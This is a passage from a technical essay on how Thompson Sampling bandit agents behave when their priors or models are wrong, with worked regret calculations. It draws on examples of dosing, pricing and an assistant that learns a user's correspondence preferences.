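If environments were drawn from the agent's prior, that prior would be correct and the entropy bound would apply. Drawing them from the real population instead can change the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most the square root of half the total divergence. Cai and colleagues assume that the actions are independent, so the total is K times the divergence for one action. The same argument works for a prior that links the actions, giving a penalty of √(D/2), where D is the total divergence.

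With 10 actions, the penalty reaches 1, the maximum possible loss per round, when KL is 0.2 nats per action. Keeping the penalty below 0.1 requires a KL below 0.002 nats per action. The bound is weaker still for a single user. When the population is just that user, D is log(1/p), and the penalty is below 1 only if p is above 13.5 percent. Dividing the entropy bound by p gives her a better bound, which at n = 10,000 is informative whenever p is above 3.4 percent.

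To show that the penalty need not shrink with n, Cai and colleagues describe a bandit in which each action is visibly labeled "safe" or "risky" with equal probability. Safe actions succeed half the time. Half of the risky actions succeed with probability ¾ and half with probability ¼, but the agent's prior gives the good kind a probability of only 1/n². If at least one action is safe, the agent tries a risky action with probability at most K/n² in each round. With K = 10 actions, there is almost certainly a safe one, and over n = 10,000 rounds the chance that the agent ever tries a risky one is about 1 in 1,000. At least one action is a good risky one about 94 percent of the time, so the average loss is close to 0.24 per round, or about 2,400 in total.

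The example shows that a wrong prior can add a constant amount of regret per round for the whole run, but it doesn't show that a small divergence can do so. At n = 10,000 the divergence is about 4.3 nats per action, more than 20 times the level at which Cai and colleagues' bound stops being informative. They call the error in the prior minimal because the divergence grows only as log n. The example also uses a different prior for each n.

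### The cost of overturning a confident belief

These bounds limit how much a wrong prior can cost. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, prove a minimum instead. Their prior puts probability 1 − ε on the wrong action being best and divides ε equally among the other K − 1 actions, one of which really is the best. The logarithm of the odds between the wrong action and the best one is then

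L₀ = log( (1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε ).

They consider any algorithm that never favours an action over another that is more likely to be best, which includes Thompson Sampling. For every gap Δ there is a bandit with successes and failures in which the expected regret, up to the point where the agent has identified the best action with error probability δ, is at least

[ (1 − δ)L₀ + 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) − 1 ] / [ 4 log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)) ].

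One example is the dosing of 5-fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, with eight dose levels. The prior puts 80 percent of its probability on a dose that is wrong for the patient, so L₀ is log 28, or 3.33. With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the minimum regret is about 6, which is equivalent to about 30 treatment cycles at a dose with that gap. A course in this example has only 12 cycles, so it would usually end before the algorithm had identified the right dose at the confidence level set by δ.

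Only about 10 of the 30 cycles come from the wrong prior. The other 20 come from requiring 99 percent certainty, which would take many cycles even with a flat prior. If the developers accept a 10 percent chance of error, the total falls to about 15.

This cost grows with log(1/p), much more slowly than Liu and Li's √(1/p). The first rate reflects how many observations the agent needs, and the second reflects how long it takes to get them. In the hard case with p = 0.001, about 68 informative observations are enough to overturn the belief, but at first the assistant makes only one per thousand rounds. Shufaro and colleagues give a lower bound, so the cost can be high for an agent that rarely tries the right action even when their formula gives a low figure. The formula gives no information if its numerator is negative, and it does not measure how much of the loss falls within a horizon that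 ends before the agent identifies the best action.

| Result | Main assumptions beyond a correct likelihood | Gives no information when |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bound divided by p | Rewards in [0, 1] | p is below √(K log K/(2n)), or 3.4% for K = 10 and n = 10,000 |
| 2n² · TV · B, Simchowitz and colleagues | Users drawn from the true distribution; mean rewards within a range of B | n is at least 1/(2 · TV) |
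| Penalty of √(K · KL/2) per round, Cai and colleagues | Users drawn from the true distribution; rewards in [0, 1]; independent actions | KL is at least 2/K per action |
| Minimum cost of a confident error, Shufaro and colleagues | Confidence in one wrong action, with the rest of the prior spread evenly | Its numerator is zero or negative |

### Why wrong priors often do little harm

These results seem to conflict with Agrawal and Goyal's guarantee for separate flat priors, which holds in every environment. Flat priors give almost no weight to any particular environment. With 10 actions, the prior probability that all the mean rewards lie within 0.01 of the user's true values is about 0.02¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷. Dividing any regret bound by that number makes it too large to be useful, yet the agent learns well.

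The agent learns well because each action starts with a one-in-ten chance of being the best, and because it can correct its belief about one action without identifying all of θ* at once. In Liu and Li's hard case, by contrast, the probability that the right action is best equals the probability of θ*. Liu and Li make no assumption about how hypotheses relate to each other, and they note that Thompson Sampling can still have low regret when a uniform prior over a fine grid of environments gives the truth exponentially little weight.

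Such structure is essential when the hypotheses are uncountable, as they are if each action's value can be any number between 0 and 1. A smooth prior then gives every exact θ* a probability of zero, even if it gives nearby hypotheses plenty of weight. Liu and Li warn that if nothing connects neighbouring hypotheses, worst-case regret grows in proportion to n under most of them. For smooth priors, p has to be the weight of a group of similar hypotheses. Dividing by p then gives a limit on the average regret within the group, though a particular member can still do worse.

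A diffuse prior is not always safe either. Honda and Takemura (2014) showed in *Optimality of Thompson sampling for Gaussian bandits depends on priors* that when rewards follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, Thompson Sampling achieves the best possible long-run regret with a uniform prior, but not with the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians designed to be uninformative. Bubeck and Liu's theorem doesn't cover this model because its rewards are unbounded.

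The results also differ in what they hold fixed as n grows. Many classical results fix the prior and the environment. Over a long enough run, it is then enough for the prior to give the truth some positive weight, a condition that Simchowitz and colleagues call a "grain of truth". In the hard case with p fixed at 0.001 and Δ at 0.112, the entropy bound divided by p exceeds the largest possible loss over 10,000 rounds, but is only 2.5 percent of the largest possible loss over a billion rounds.

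Worst-case results use whichever environment or prior is hardest for each n. Liu and Li's gap shrinks as n grows, so the two actions remain hard to tell apart. In the example with safe and risky actions, the weight on the good kind shrinks as 1/n². This is how Cai and colleagues explain the apparent conflict. Recovery that takes a million rounds helps little when the assistant will serve a user 10,000 times. The worst case for n = 10,000 is therefore the safer guide, unless the developers know something about her that rules it out.

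Simulations by Shufaro and colleagues show that a wrong prior can have only a mild effect. They simulated 10,000 patients over 11 scored cycles and built priors from a dosing model deliberately fitted to unrepresentative groups of patients. Thompson Sampling's average regret was 1.66 with the correctly fitted model and 1.83 with the most biased one, still much lower than the 3.07 with a flat prior.

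However, none of these priors was very confident. They were based on how often each dose had turned out best after a given recommendation, and on average they left 1.7 to 1.8 nats of uncertainty, about as much as a choice among five or six equally likely doses. A prior with 80 percent on one dose leaves about 0.9 nats. When Shufaro and colleagues instead followed the model's recommendation without further learning, biased fitting raised regret from 1.83 to around 3.5. The wrong priors did little harm because they left the algorithm uncertain enough to try other doses.

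### Checking a given prior

The simplest check is to compare 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, with the prior probability that the user's best action is best. That prior probability is also the chance that the assistant takes the action in the first round. Cai and colleagues point out that if the prior is correct, Thompson Sampling takes an action whose prior probability of being best is below 1/n less than once on average over the whole run. Rarely trying such actions saves effort in that case, but an assistant with a wrong prior may never collect the data that would correct it.

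The next step is to estimate p, or the divergence between the prior and the real population, and compare the resulting bound with the horizon. Suppose the prior gives 0.1 percent probability to users who want to approve every reply, and a survey finds that they make up 2 percent. Suppose also that the prior is right about how values vary within this group and among all other users. The total variation distance is then 0.019, so the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues is informative only for the first 26 rounds. The total divergence is about 0.041 nats. With K = 10 and n = 10,000, the version of Cai and colleagues' bound that uses the total divergence limits average regret to about 1,770.

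Dividing the bound of 339 by each group's prior weight gives a better answer. The other users have 99.9 percent of the prior weight, so their average regret is at most 339/0.999, or just over 339. Even if everyone in the 2 percent group loses the full 10,000, average regret across the population is at most about 533.

That may be acceptable to the company, but it guarantees nothing to the 2 percent. For them, the limit is 339/0.001, or 339,000. The developers then have to look at how much the favoured action reveals about these users' wishes. If each unapproved reply produces as much evidence as in the θ₂ example, the assistant needs about 12 rounds to reach even odds. If unapproved replies produce no such evidence, the assistant has to wait until it draws the right hypothesis by chance, which at first happens about once in a thousand rounds.

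## What happens when the truth is outside the model

If no hypothesis matches what the user values, p is 0, and dividing the bound by p gives no limit. Measuring the distance between her values and the prior doesn't help either, because total variation distance is at its maximum of 1 and KL divergence is infinite.

A smooth prior at least puts weight on hypotheses arbitrarily close to θ*. A prior that excludes θ* and everything near it is a harder problem.

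### Passive data favour the closest hypothesis

Updating compares the remaining hypotheses only with each other. Suppose the assistant handles every message the same way and satisfies the user 60 percent of the time, but it considers only two possible satisfaction rates, 50 percent and 80 percent. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 50 percent by 0.5/0.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.2. On average, the log odds rise by about 0.085 per message. An assistant that starts with even odds typically favours the wrong rate of 50 percent by about 4,700 to 1 after 100 messages.

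The KL divergence, which Cai and colleagues used to compare a prior with a population, can also measure how badly a hypothesis predicts observations. If g(x) is the true probability of an observation x and f(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

KL(g‖f) = Σₓ g(x) · log( g(x)/f(x) ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0 if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.020 for the 50 percent hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80 percent one. The difference, 0.085, is how much the log odds rise per message.

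*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this result to much richer models.

Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge. For example, if the true rate is 50 percent and the hypotheses are 40 and 60 percent, both fit equally well and the log odds follow a random walk. After many observations, the agent is probably almost certain of one hypothesis at any given time, but it keeps switching between the two.

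### When the agent's actions determine the data

Berk's theorem assumes that the agent's choices do not affect the data. When an agent chooses its actions, the hypothesis closest to the truth may differ from one action to another. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) work out the consequences for Thompson Sampling in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*.

Their basic model has two actions and two hypotheses, here called A and B. Hypothesis A recommends action 1 and B recommends action 2. Rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the agent knows this but is wrong about the means. Let λ₁ be the expected change in the log odds of A over B when the agent takes action 1, and λ₂ the same for action 2. This is the drift, and for each action i it equals

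λᵢ = KL(truth‖B) − KL(truth‖A) = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) · (gᵢ − (Aᵢ + Bᵢ)/2),

where gᵢ is the true mean reward of action i, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the means that the hypotheses predict. The drift is positive if the true mean is closer to A's prediction and negative if it is closer to B's.

In Dai and colleagues' main simulations, A predicts rewards of 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, and B predicts the reverse. The cases differ only in the true rewards. The table gives the long-run results, including the shares and losses derived from the paper's formulas.

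| Case | True means of actions 1 and 2 | λ₁ and λ₂ | Long-run belief | Share of action 1 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.2 and −0.4 | Certain of A or certain of B | 100% or 0% | 0 or 0.4 |
| Uniform dominance | 0.7 and −0.7 | 1.4 and 1.4 | Certain of A | 100% | 0 |
| Self-defeating | −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.4 and 1.2 | Never settles | 75% | 0.1 |

In the self-confirming case, the action that is best under each hypothesis produces results that support that hypothesis. Both actions are fairly good, so whichever the agent tries more often looks like the good one. On average, the agent's belief moves towards A when it gives A a probability above 25 percent, and towards B when that probability is lower. Chance results early on can move the belief across this threshold in either direction.

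The paper uses the symbol p* for both the threshold and the probability of ending on A, but these are different quantities. If the agent starts from even odds, a continuous-time approximation puts the probability of ending on A at about 77 percent. In the other 23 percent of runs, the agent ends up taking the worse action forever and loses about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

Under uniform dominance, A fits better whatever the agent does, so the agent becomes certain of A. Regret per round then falls to zero if the best action under A is truly the best, as it is here. But a hypothesis can fit best under every action and still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose the true means are 0.55 and 0.65, A predicts 0.6 and 0.5, and B predicts 0.2 and 0.9. A is closer to the true mean for both actions, so the agent settles on action 1 and loses 0.1 per round.

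In the self-defeating case, both actions are bad, and the action that is best under each hypothesis turns out worse than that hypothesis predicts. The more the agent believes A, the more often it takes action 1, and the more evidence it collects against A. Its beliefs never converge, but they have a stable long-run distribution. In the long run, the evidence from the two actions must cancel out, so the share of action 1, α, satisfies αλ₁ + (1 − α)λ₂ = 0, which gives α = 75 percent.

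An agent in this state can look certain. In the same continuous-time approximation, it is more than 99 percent sure of A about a third of the time.

Drifts with opposite signs can occur only if both hypotheses are false, because no action produces evidence that counts against a true hypothesis on average. Liu and Li's hard case is the borderline, where one drift is zero because the favoured action reveals nothing. The classification doesn't depend on why the hypotheses are false, so it also covers a wrong value for the best action or a false model of the user's choices. Tempered posteriors scale down every update by a constant factor, which leaves the signs of the drifts unchanged.

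If hypotheses A and B recommend the same action, Thompson Sampling always takes it. The agent still learns which hypothesis better predicts that action's rewards, but this never changes what it does. If another action is actually best, the agent loses the full difference in expected reward between the two actions every round.

A pricing example shows how the direction of an error can matter. A firm believes that demand is either 8 or 12 at a price of zero and falls by 1 for each unit of price, so it believes its best price is 4 or 6, respectively. Demand is actually 12.5 at a price of zero and falls by 1.5 for each unit of price. At a price of 6 the firm sells 3.5 units on average, which is closer to the 2 it expects if demand starts at 8, so it moves towards a price of 4. There it sells 6.5 units on average, which is closer to the 8 it expects if demand starts at 12, so it moves back towards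 6.

If demand instead starts at 7.5 and falls by 0.5 per unit of price, sales at each price support the belief that led the firm to choose it. The firm can then stay at 4 forever, earning 22 per round instead of 27. Dai and colleagues show that in this model a firm can get stuck like this only if it overestimates customers' price sensitivity, and can cycle between prices only if it underestimates it.

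### Larger sets of hypotheses

With M hypotheses, the agent's beliefs correspond to M − 1 log odds, each comparing one hypothesis with a fixed reference hypothesis. The action each hypothesis recommends has a vector of drifts, which are the average changes it causes in these log odds. Thompson Sampling picks a hypothesis with its posterior probability and takes the action it recommends, so the expected change in the log odds is the average of these vectors, weighted by the agent's beliefs.

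If no weighted average of the vectors is zero, the log odds grow without limit, and the probability of at least one hypothesis goes to zero. The same test then applies to the remaining hypotheses. The process can end with one hypothesis or with a small group that keep lowering each other's probability.

If the vectors can cancel, the outcome depends on whether the drift pushes beliefs back towards the balance point or away from it. Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions for both, but some cases remain open, including possible deterministic cycles.

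They also calculate the probability that a balance point among all M hypotheses exists when the drifts are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. It is 2^(1−M), which is one half for two hypotheses and 1 in 512 for ten. An agent with many hypotheses should therefore usually discard most of them. The exact figure means little for a preference-learning agent, though, because reward functions that agree about most things have similar drifts, not independent ones.

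An agent can discard hypotheses and still choose bad actions based on those that remain. Dai and colleagues conclude that average regret is not guaranteed to fall without further assumptions about how the model is wrong.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium and what sampling changes

Economists studied this feedback before anyone applied it to Thompson Sampling. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define how badly a hypothesis θ fits when the agent takes each action a with frequency σ(a):

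K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) · KL(true results of a ‖ results of a under θ).

For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of action frequencies and a belief. Every action the agent takes must be optimal under the belief, and the belief may give weight only to hypotheses with the smallest K at those frequencies. K gives zero weight to actions the agent never takes, so the agent can be completely wrong about them. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

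In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Charging 2 earns 68 on average and charging 10 earns 20, but the seller considers only a range of demand curves that excludes the true one. If the seller always charges one price, every curve in that range that best fits the results implies that the other price would earn more. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 of every 36 periods, so this self-defeating model costs the seller fairly little, an average of 1.33 per period compared with always charging 2.

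Both possible long-run outcomes in Dai and colleagues' self-confirming case are Berk–Nash equilibria, and Thompson Sampling's random draws help determine which one the agent reaches. The self-defeating case also has an equilibrium, in which the agent takes action 1 in 75 percent of rounds, but it requires the agent's belief to stay at exactly one half. Under Thompson Sampling, the agent also takes action 1 in 75 percent of rounds, but its beliefs never stop changing, so Dai and colleagues place this case outside the equilibrium framework.

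*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves a related result for agents that maximize their immediate expected reward. Even if their actions never settle, any limit of the action frequencies is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as long as all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions taken. A and B make different predictions, so the result does not cover them.

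*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) shows that a Bayesian learner can stay near a wrong equilibrium even when its model contains the truth, provided its initial belief is concentrated near that equilibrium.

Exploration can even make things worse. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) gives an example in which a seller chooses among a low, a middle and a high price. One hypothesis predicts profits of −3, 0 and 1, in that order, and the other predicts 1, 0 and −3. The true profits are −1.3, −0.3 and −1.3, so the middle price is best.

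A seller that cares only about immediate profit eventually chooses the middle price and stays there, because both hypotheses predict the same result at that price and its beliefs stop changing. A sufficiently patient seller keeps experimenting with the high and low prices because it expects to learn which is better, and its beliefs never converge.

A Thompson Sampling seller would also alternate between the high and low prices. Neither hypothesis ranks the middle price first, so the seller would never choose it and would lose 1 per round forever. Thompson Sampling only takes actions that are best under at least one of its hypotheses, which rules out a compromise that is second-best under all of them.

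### When a false model is good enough

A false model can still lead to the best action if it is right about what the choice depends on. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a worker who faces a progressive income tax but believes the tax rate on extra income is constant. If she mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on extra income, she works too much. If she instead fits a straight line with a free intercept, she learns the correct average rate on extra income at the amount she works. With normally distributed income shocks, she then chooses exactly the right effort despite being wrong about the tax schedule.

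In a bandit, Thompson sampling still has sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round goes to zero, if two conditions hold. The first is that one hypothesis is closest to the truth under every action, so that the agent settles on it. The second is that this hypothesis's errors are less than half of the gap it predicts between its best action and the next best, so that its top-ranked action really is the best. For example, a hypothesis that values action 1 at 0.8 and the other nine actions at 0.3 meets the second condition if it is wrong by less than 0.25 about each action.

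Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack show that when an agent has only two hypotheses, its beliefs always converge if the same hypothesis is at least as close to the truth under every action. A small enough error in an otherwise correct hypothesis does not change which of the two is closer.

### Would the preferred action expose the hypothesis?

Developers can apply the drift test to each hypothesis the agent might settle on. They take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, estimate how users the prior may have left out would respond to it, and check which hypothesis best predicts those responses.

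Suppose the assistant can reply immediately, reply in a daily batch, or wait for approval. The numbers below are probabilities of success.

| | Immediately | Daily batch | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Dissatisfied user | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Tolerant user | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the assistant considers only A and B, the user's dissatisfaction with immediate replies is evidence against A and for B, and her dissatisfaction with batches is evidence against B and for A. This evidence doesn't help her, because waiting isn't the best action under either hypothesis. The assistant alternates between the two ways of sending and loses 0.5 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

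Adding C solves her problem. C is wrong about all three actions, but it fits her reactions to each one best and correctly ranks waiting first. The assistant therefore settles on C and has sublinear regret.

The tolerant user is at greater risk, even when the model includes C. Her 70 percent success rate for immediate replies is closer to A's prediction than to C's, so an assistant that comes to favour A may never stop favouring it. It would then lose 0.2 per round, or about 2,000 in total.

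A is the best available explanation of the data, so the posterior cannot reveal this error, but comparing A's prediction with the actual success rate can. If A were true, 700 successes in 1,000 immediate replies would be almost eight standard errors below the expected 800. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack consider the objection that an agent would notice such problems and rethink its model. They answer in part that their analysis describes what happens before the agent runs such a test.

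Even that test would fail if the user valued immediate replies at exactly 0.8. A's prediction would then be correct for the only action the assistant takes, and the assistant would keep losing 0.1 per round because immediate replies provide no evidence of how much she would value being asked.

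## Bounded regret from known structure, and what false structure does

An assistant that satisfies the user 80 percent of the time by replying immediately has no reason to try anything else. If it knew that the best way of handling her messages would satisfy her 90 percent of the time, it would know that there was a better way to find. Knowledge of this kind can keep an agent's total regret below a fixed limit however long the agent runs, for each user and not just on average over a prior. We can calculate how accurate the knowledge has to be for this to work.

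### Recognizing the best action

In a fixed environment, the regret of a good general-purpose algorithm grows in proportion to log n. An action may have given poor results only by chance, so the agent has to retry it now and then. Suppose instead the agent knows μ*, the mean reward of the best action, and a number ε > 0 such that every other action is worse by at least ε. An action whose average settles near μ* must then be the best one, and the agent can stop trying the others.

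Lai and Robbins first observed in 1984 that regret can stay bounded when an agent knows both reward distributions but not which one belongs to which action. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, worked out how the bound depends on the gap. They assume sub-Gaussian rewards, which here means extreme rewards are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 meet this assumption.

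For two actions with a known gap Δ, their policy uses a threshold halfway between the two means, at μ* − Δ/2. The agent tries each action once. From then on, it takes the action with the higher average if that average is above the threshold, and otherwise tries both again. Its regret is at most

Δ + 16/Δ

for every n. After s tries, the worse action's average is still above the threshold with probability at most exp(−sΔ²/8), and these probabilities add up to at most 8/Δ². The same sum limits how often the best action's average is below the threshold. Together they allow about 16/Δ² mistakes, each of which costs Δ. For Δ = 0.2, the limit is about 80.

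Bubeck and colleagues also showed that knowing only the gap is not enough to keep regret bounded. Suppose action 1 always pays 0 and action 2 pays either Δ or −Δ on average. Taking action 1 reveals nothing about action 2, so the agent has to keep trying action 2, and in one of the two environments its regret after n rounds is at least log(nΔ²/2)/(4Δ). This bound is only 6.6 for Δ = 0.2 and n = 10,000, but it grows without limit as n increases.

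Bubeck and colleagues also claimed that regret grows as log n for an agent that knows only μ*. On the paper's web page, they now say that the proof is wrong and add, "We do not know if the theorem holds true." Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, call the claim incorrect and give an algorithm that needs only μ* to keep regret bounded. After N tries of an action, the algorithm keeps it as a candidate if its average reward is above μ* − √(4 log N / N). It picks a candidate at random, or tries every action once if there are none. The threshold rises towards μ* as data accumulate, so the agent doesn't need to know the gap. With two actions, regret is at most 36 log(17/Δ)/Δ + 3Δ for every n, or about 800 when Δ = 0.2.

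### Two sampling rules that use the same facts

Bubeck and Liu showed that Thompson Sampling can also use this information if the developers build it into the prior. With two actions and a known gap, either action 1 has mean μ* and action 2 has mean μ* − Δ, or the reverse. The agent gives each of these two hypotheses a prior probability of one half and treats rewards as normally distributed with variance 1. It tries each action once, then samples from the posterior as usual.

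If action 1 pays x, the log odds that action 1 is the best one change by

Δ · ( x − (μ* − Δ/2) ).

If action 2 gives a reward of x, the log odds change by the same amount in the opposite direction. A reward above μ* − Δ/2 therefore counts in favour of the action that produced it, and a reward below counts against that action. When μ* and Δ are correct, the log odds move towards the truth by Δ²/2 per round on average, whichever action the agent takes. In Liu and Li's hard case, by contrast, the favoured action revealed nothing.

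Theorem 2 of Bubeck and Liu's paper says that for every n,

Rₙ(θ) ≤ Δ + 578/Δ.

This bounds individual regret, unlike their 14√(nK) bound. It holds in both environments and for any sub-Gaussian rewards with the right means, even though the agent treats the rewards as normally distributed.

The proof bounds the number of wrong choices. At most about 32/Δ² of them happen while the worse action's average is too high by more than Δ/4. If neither action's average is misleading by more than that, the probability of a wrong choice in round t is at most exp(−tΔ²/4), which adds at most 4/Δ². In the remaining rounds, the best action's average is too low by more than Δ/4. If the best action has had more than a quarter of the tries, such a large error is unlikely to have lasted, and these rounds add at most 512/Δ². If it has had fewer, the agent has mostly taken the worse action, whose results are evidence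 against it, and these rounds add at most 30/Δ².

For Δ = 0.2 the limit is 2,890, which is more than the agent could lose in its first 14,000 rounds. Bubeck and Liu did not try to find the best constant, and in their simulations Thompson Sampling did better than the threshold policy, whose limit is 80. A continuous-time approximation of the log odds gives an actual regret of about 2.8/Δ, or 14, for Thompson Sampling.

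Theorem 3 covers K actions when the agent knows μ* and a lower bound ε on the gaps. The prior treats every action as equally likely to be the best and spreads the means of the others evenly over all values below μ* − ε. The agent then takes action i with a probability proportional to

exp( −⅓ Σ (x − μ*)² ) ÷ ∫ exp( −⅓ Σ (x − v)² ) dv,

where the sums run over the rewards of action i and the integral over all v below μ* − ε. The ratio compares how well μ* explains the action's rewards with how well lower means explain them. The factor ⅓ corresponds to a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, which the proof needs. The theorem states that

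Rₙ(θ) ≤ Σ ( Δᵢ + (80 + log(Δᵢ/ε)) / Δᵢ ),

summed over all actions except the best. (The steps of the proof actually give a factor of about 8 in front of the logarithm, which matters only if ε is much smaller than the gaps.) The proof allows each worse action a fixed number of tries. After that, μ* explains its results so badly that the agent rarely chooses it again, unless the best action has been unlucky, which happens only a limited number of times.

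For a user to whom one way of handling messages is worth 0.8 and the other nine are worth 0.3, the limit with ε = 0.5 is about 1,445. Rewards between 0 and 1 vary less than the theorem allows, so the developers can double them before applying the rule, which lowers the limit in the original units to about 365. Russo and Van Roy's bound on Bayesian regret is close to that, at 339 after 10,000 rounds, but the limit of 365 holds for this particular user and stays the same even after a billion rounds.

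### When the claimed best value is wrong

Both theorems require the claimed values to be true. Neither paper works out what the two-action rule does when μ* is wrong, but the drift test from *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* makes the calculation short. Suppose the true means are 0.7 and 0.5, the variance is 1, and the agent is right that Δ = 0.2 but wrong about μ*, which is really 0.7. The middle columns of the table show how much each try of an action moves the log odds, on average, towards the better action.

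| Claimed μ* | Threshold | Better action | Worse action | Long-run behaviour | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.06 | −0.02 | Settles on either action | 0 or 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.02 | +0.02 | Settles on the better action | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.02 | +0.06 | Never settles | 0.05 |

If the agent believes that the best action is worth 0.9, both actions return less than it expects, as in the self-defeating case. The worse action's shortfall is three times as large, so the agent takes that action a quarter of the time and loses an average of 0.05 per round, or about 500 over 10,000 rounds.

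If the agent believes that the best action is worth 0.5, both actions look good enough, as in the self-confirming case. In a continuous-time approximation, it settles on the worse action in about one run in eight and then loses 0.2 per round, or about 2,000 in total. In the other runs, it loses very little. On average, the agent loses about half as much when it understates μ* by 0.2 as when it overstates it by 0.2, but nearly all of the loss falls on a few users.

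The rule works if the threshold lies between the two true means, which here requires a claimed μ* between 0.6 and 0.8. We can also limit the regret inside this range. Let S be the log odds in favour of the better action, g the true gap, and d the distance from the threshold to the nearer of the true means. The agent chooses wrongly with probability 1/(1 + e^S), which is at most e^(−κS) for any κ between 0 and 1. With κ = d/Δ, where Δ is the claimed gap and at least as large as d, the average of e^(−κS) shrinks by a factor of at least exp(−d²/2) in every round. Adding up the rounds gives

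Rₙ(θ*) ≤ g · (1 + 2/d²).

With the correct μ*, d is 0.1 and the bound is about 40, lower than the 2,890 from Theorem 2. If the claimed μ* is off by 0.05 in either direction, the bound rises to 160. If it is off by 0.09, the bound is 4,000, which is more than the agent could lose in 10,000 rounds. So regret stays bounded throughout the range, but near its edges the bound may be too large to be useful.

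The loss starts small just outside the range. An agent that claims 0.82 takes the worse action 8 percent of the time and loses 0.017 per round.

The claimed gap can be wrong too. If μ* is correct, the threshold stays between the means as long as the claimed gap is less than twice the true gap, or 0.4 in the example. A claimed gap of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.45, below both means, so the agent can settle on the worse action. If the claimed gap is too small, the threshold stays between the means but lies close to the best one, so the agent learns slowly. Bubeck and colleagues found this for their policy, whose regret becomes of order Δ/ε² if the developers enter a cautiously small ε in place of Δ.

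Claiming a small gap to be cautious also leaves less room for error in μ*. With a claimed gap of 0.02, the threshold is only 0.01 below the claimed μ*, so overstating μ* by more than 0.01 puts even the best action below the threshold. In the algorithm from Garivier and colleagues, the threshold approaches the claimed μ*, so any overstatement eventually removes the best action from the candidates, though with a claimed μ* of 0.72 this takes more than 100,000 tries of that action. After that, both actions fail the test, the agent tries them equally often, and it loses 0.1 per round.

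Relying on this structure is worth the risk only if the developers are very sure of it or the assistant will run for far longer than 10,000 rounds. For an agent that knows neither μ* nor Δ, the classic long-run regret with normal rewards is 2 log(n)/Δ, or about 92 in this example, and Garivier and colleagues point out that actual regret can stay far below this rate for a long time. Correct values of μ* and Δ bring regret down to about 14, so they reduce it by at most some tens of units over 10,000 rounds. A μ* that is 0.2 too high adds about 500 units of regret, and one that is 0.2 too low adds about 2,000 for an unlucky user.

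### What an assistant would have to know about its user

For the assistant that handles correspondence, μ* is the user's average satisfaction if it always handled her messages in the best available way. Developers can't get this number from the rating scale, because a user who is hard to please may never average more than 0.7 on a scale that goes up to 1. If they set μ* to 0.9 based on earlier users, the assistant will keep abandoning the best way of handling this user's messages because it expects something better. If a user is more generous than the earlier ones, the assistant can mistake a mediocre way for the best one.

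An agent can know μ* when success has an objective definition and at least one available action is certain to achieve it. For example, a coding assistant may know that one of its tools always produces a program that passes the tests, but not which tool. When the reward is a person's satisfaction, the most direct evidence of μ* is her ratings of somebody who already handled her messages as well as the assistant could. Estimating her average rating to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about 400 ratings if their variance is 1, or at most about 100 if they lie between 0 and 1. By the time the developers have that many ratings, they probably know which way of handling messages she prefers.

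The gap ε assumes that her second choice is clearly worse than her first, but people often have near ties, such as between getting a reply sent within one hour and within two. If μ* is right, a false ε does limited damage. Under the two-action rule, the assistant can only settle on a way whose value is above μ* − ε/2, so in the long run it loses less than ε/2 per round. With ε = 0.2, the loss could still be up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. For a true near tie, it is much smaller because the two ways are worth almost the same.

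Developers could also settle for an action that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) counts a loss only when an action's mean is below a chosen level, and finds that this kind of regret can stay bounded if the agent is allowed a small probability of error. The chosen level plays a similar role to the threshold in the two-action rule. It expresses what the developers will accept, so it can't be false in the same way, but it can be higher than any action's mean.

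Newer algorithms can handle a level that no action reaches. SELECT, the algorithm in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024), keeps the shortfall bounded if some action reaches the level. If none does, its ordinary regret still grows more slowly than n, at nearly the same rate as a standard algorithm's. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) takes a similar approach for radio transmitters. When the target is out of reach, its agent falls back on Thompson Sampling with fresh priors, and regret grows no faster than (log n)². If developers overestimated how satisfied a user could be, an assistant with such a fallback would not keep switching forever. But it would still not look for anything better than "good enough", so a level of 0.5 would leave a user with 0.5 when she could have had 0.7.

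### Assuming that a new user resembles earlier ones

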